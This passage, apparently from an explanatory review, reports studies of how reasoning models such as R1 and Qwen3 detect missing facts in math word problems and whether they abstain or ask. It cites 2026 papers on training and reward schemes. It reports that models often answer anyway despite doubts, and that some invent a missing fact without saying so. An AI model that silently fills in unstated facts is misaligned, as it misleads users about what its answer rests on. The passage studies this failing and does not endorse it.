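R1 also detected most of the missing facts in the GSM8K problems. Doubt about whether the problem was solvable appeared in 95.5% of its responses, on average by the second step of its reasoning, but R1 usually answered anyway. This looks more like a failure to act on signs of a missing fact than a failure to detect them. But R1's long responses contain many doubts, and the paper's main results don't show how often doubts about solvability appeared for complete problems.

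The definition of success is also narrow, because it counts only refusals and requests for the missing information. Suppose a problem says that James runs three sprints three times a week but omits their length. Replying that he runs nine times the length of one sprint is correct and useful, but it would not count as a success. A model trained on the original problem might also fill in the missing length of 60 meters.

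### Tests from 2026

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reused the missing-fact problems, together with incomplete questions on history, science and medicine. It measured separately how often a model explicitly recognized that information was missing and how often it abstained. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from 2025, recognized the missing information in 52.9% of cases and abstained in 21.1%. For a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning, the figures were 45.3% and 18.6%. By this measure, the models failed to recognize missing information in about half the cases, so failing to abstain after recognizing it is only part of the problem.

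Telling the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information raised abstention to 65.8% for Qwen3 and 52.7% for the smaller model. This was a much larger improvement than the guarantee produced on RoR-Bench, perhaps because the instruction specified the fault to look for. Gu and colleagues also trained both models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. Abstention rose to 72.4% for Qwen3 and 88.5% for the smaller model, and responses to incomplete questions shrank from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. Accuracy on complete questions dropped somewhat, from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also links shorter reasoning with better abstention.

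In *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (August 2026), Tong, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B with different rewards to test whether rewarding only correct final answers makes models worse at handling missing facts. Their response score is highest for asking about the missing fact, lower for an answer that treats it as an unknown, lower still for a plain refusal, and lowest for inventing the fact without saying so. The table shows results on GSM8K and on UMWP, an older set of unanswerable word problems.

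| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) | UMWP response score | UMWP refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 33.5 | 72.6 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 93.9 | 8.8 | 74.1 |
| Added reward for saying "I don't know" | 88.0 | 45.7 | 95.2 |
| Added rewards for asking, conditional answers and refusals | 91.5 | 51.5 | 91.3 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised GSM8K accuracy by 10 points and cut the response score by almost three quarters. But the refusal rate hardly changed, so this training may have made the model's responses less helpful without making it less likely to refuse. The response score also favors the team's method, because the team used the same categories to set that method's training rewards.

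Training a model to handle incomplete problems better made it somewhat worse at ordinary ones. In a shorter training run, Tong and colleagues varied the share of training problems that lacked a fact. Raising it from 10% to 50% increased the score on their own set of 274 altered problems from 28.3 to 53.2, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 92.5% to 82.1%.
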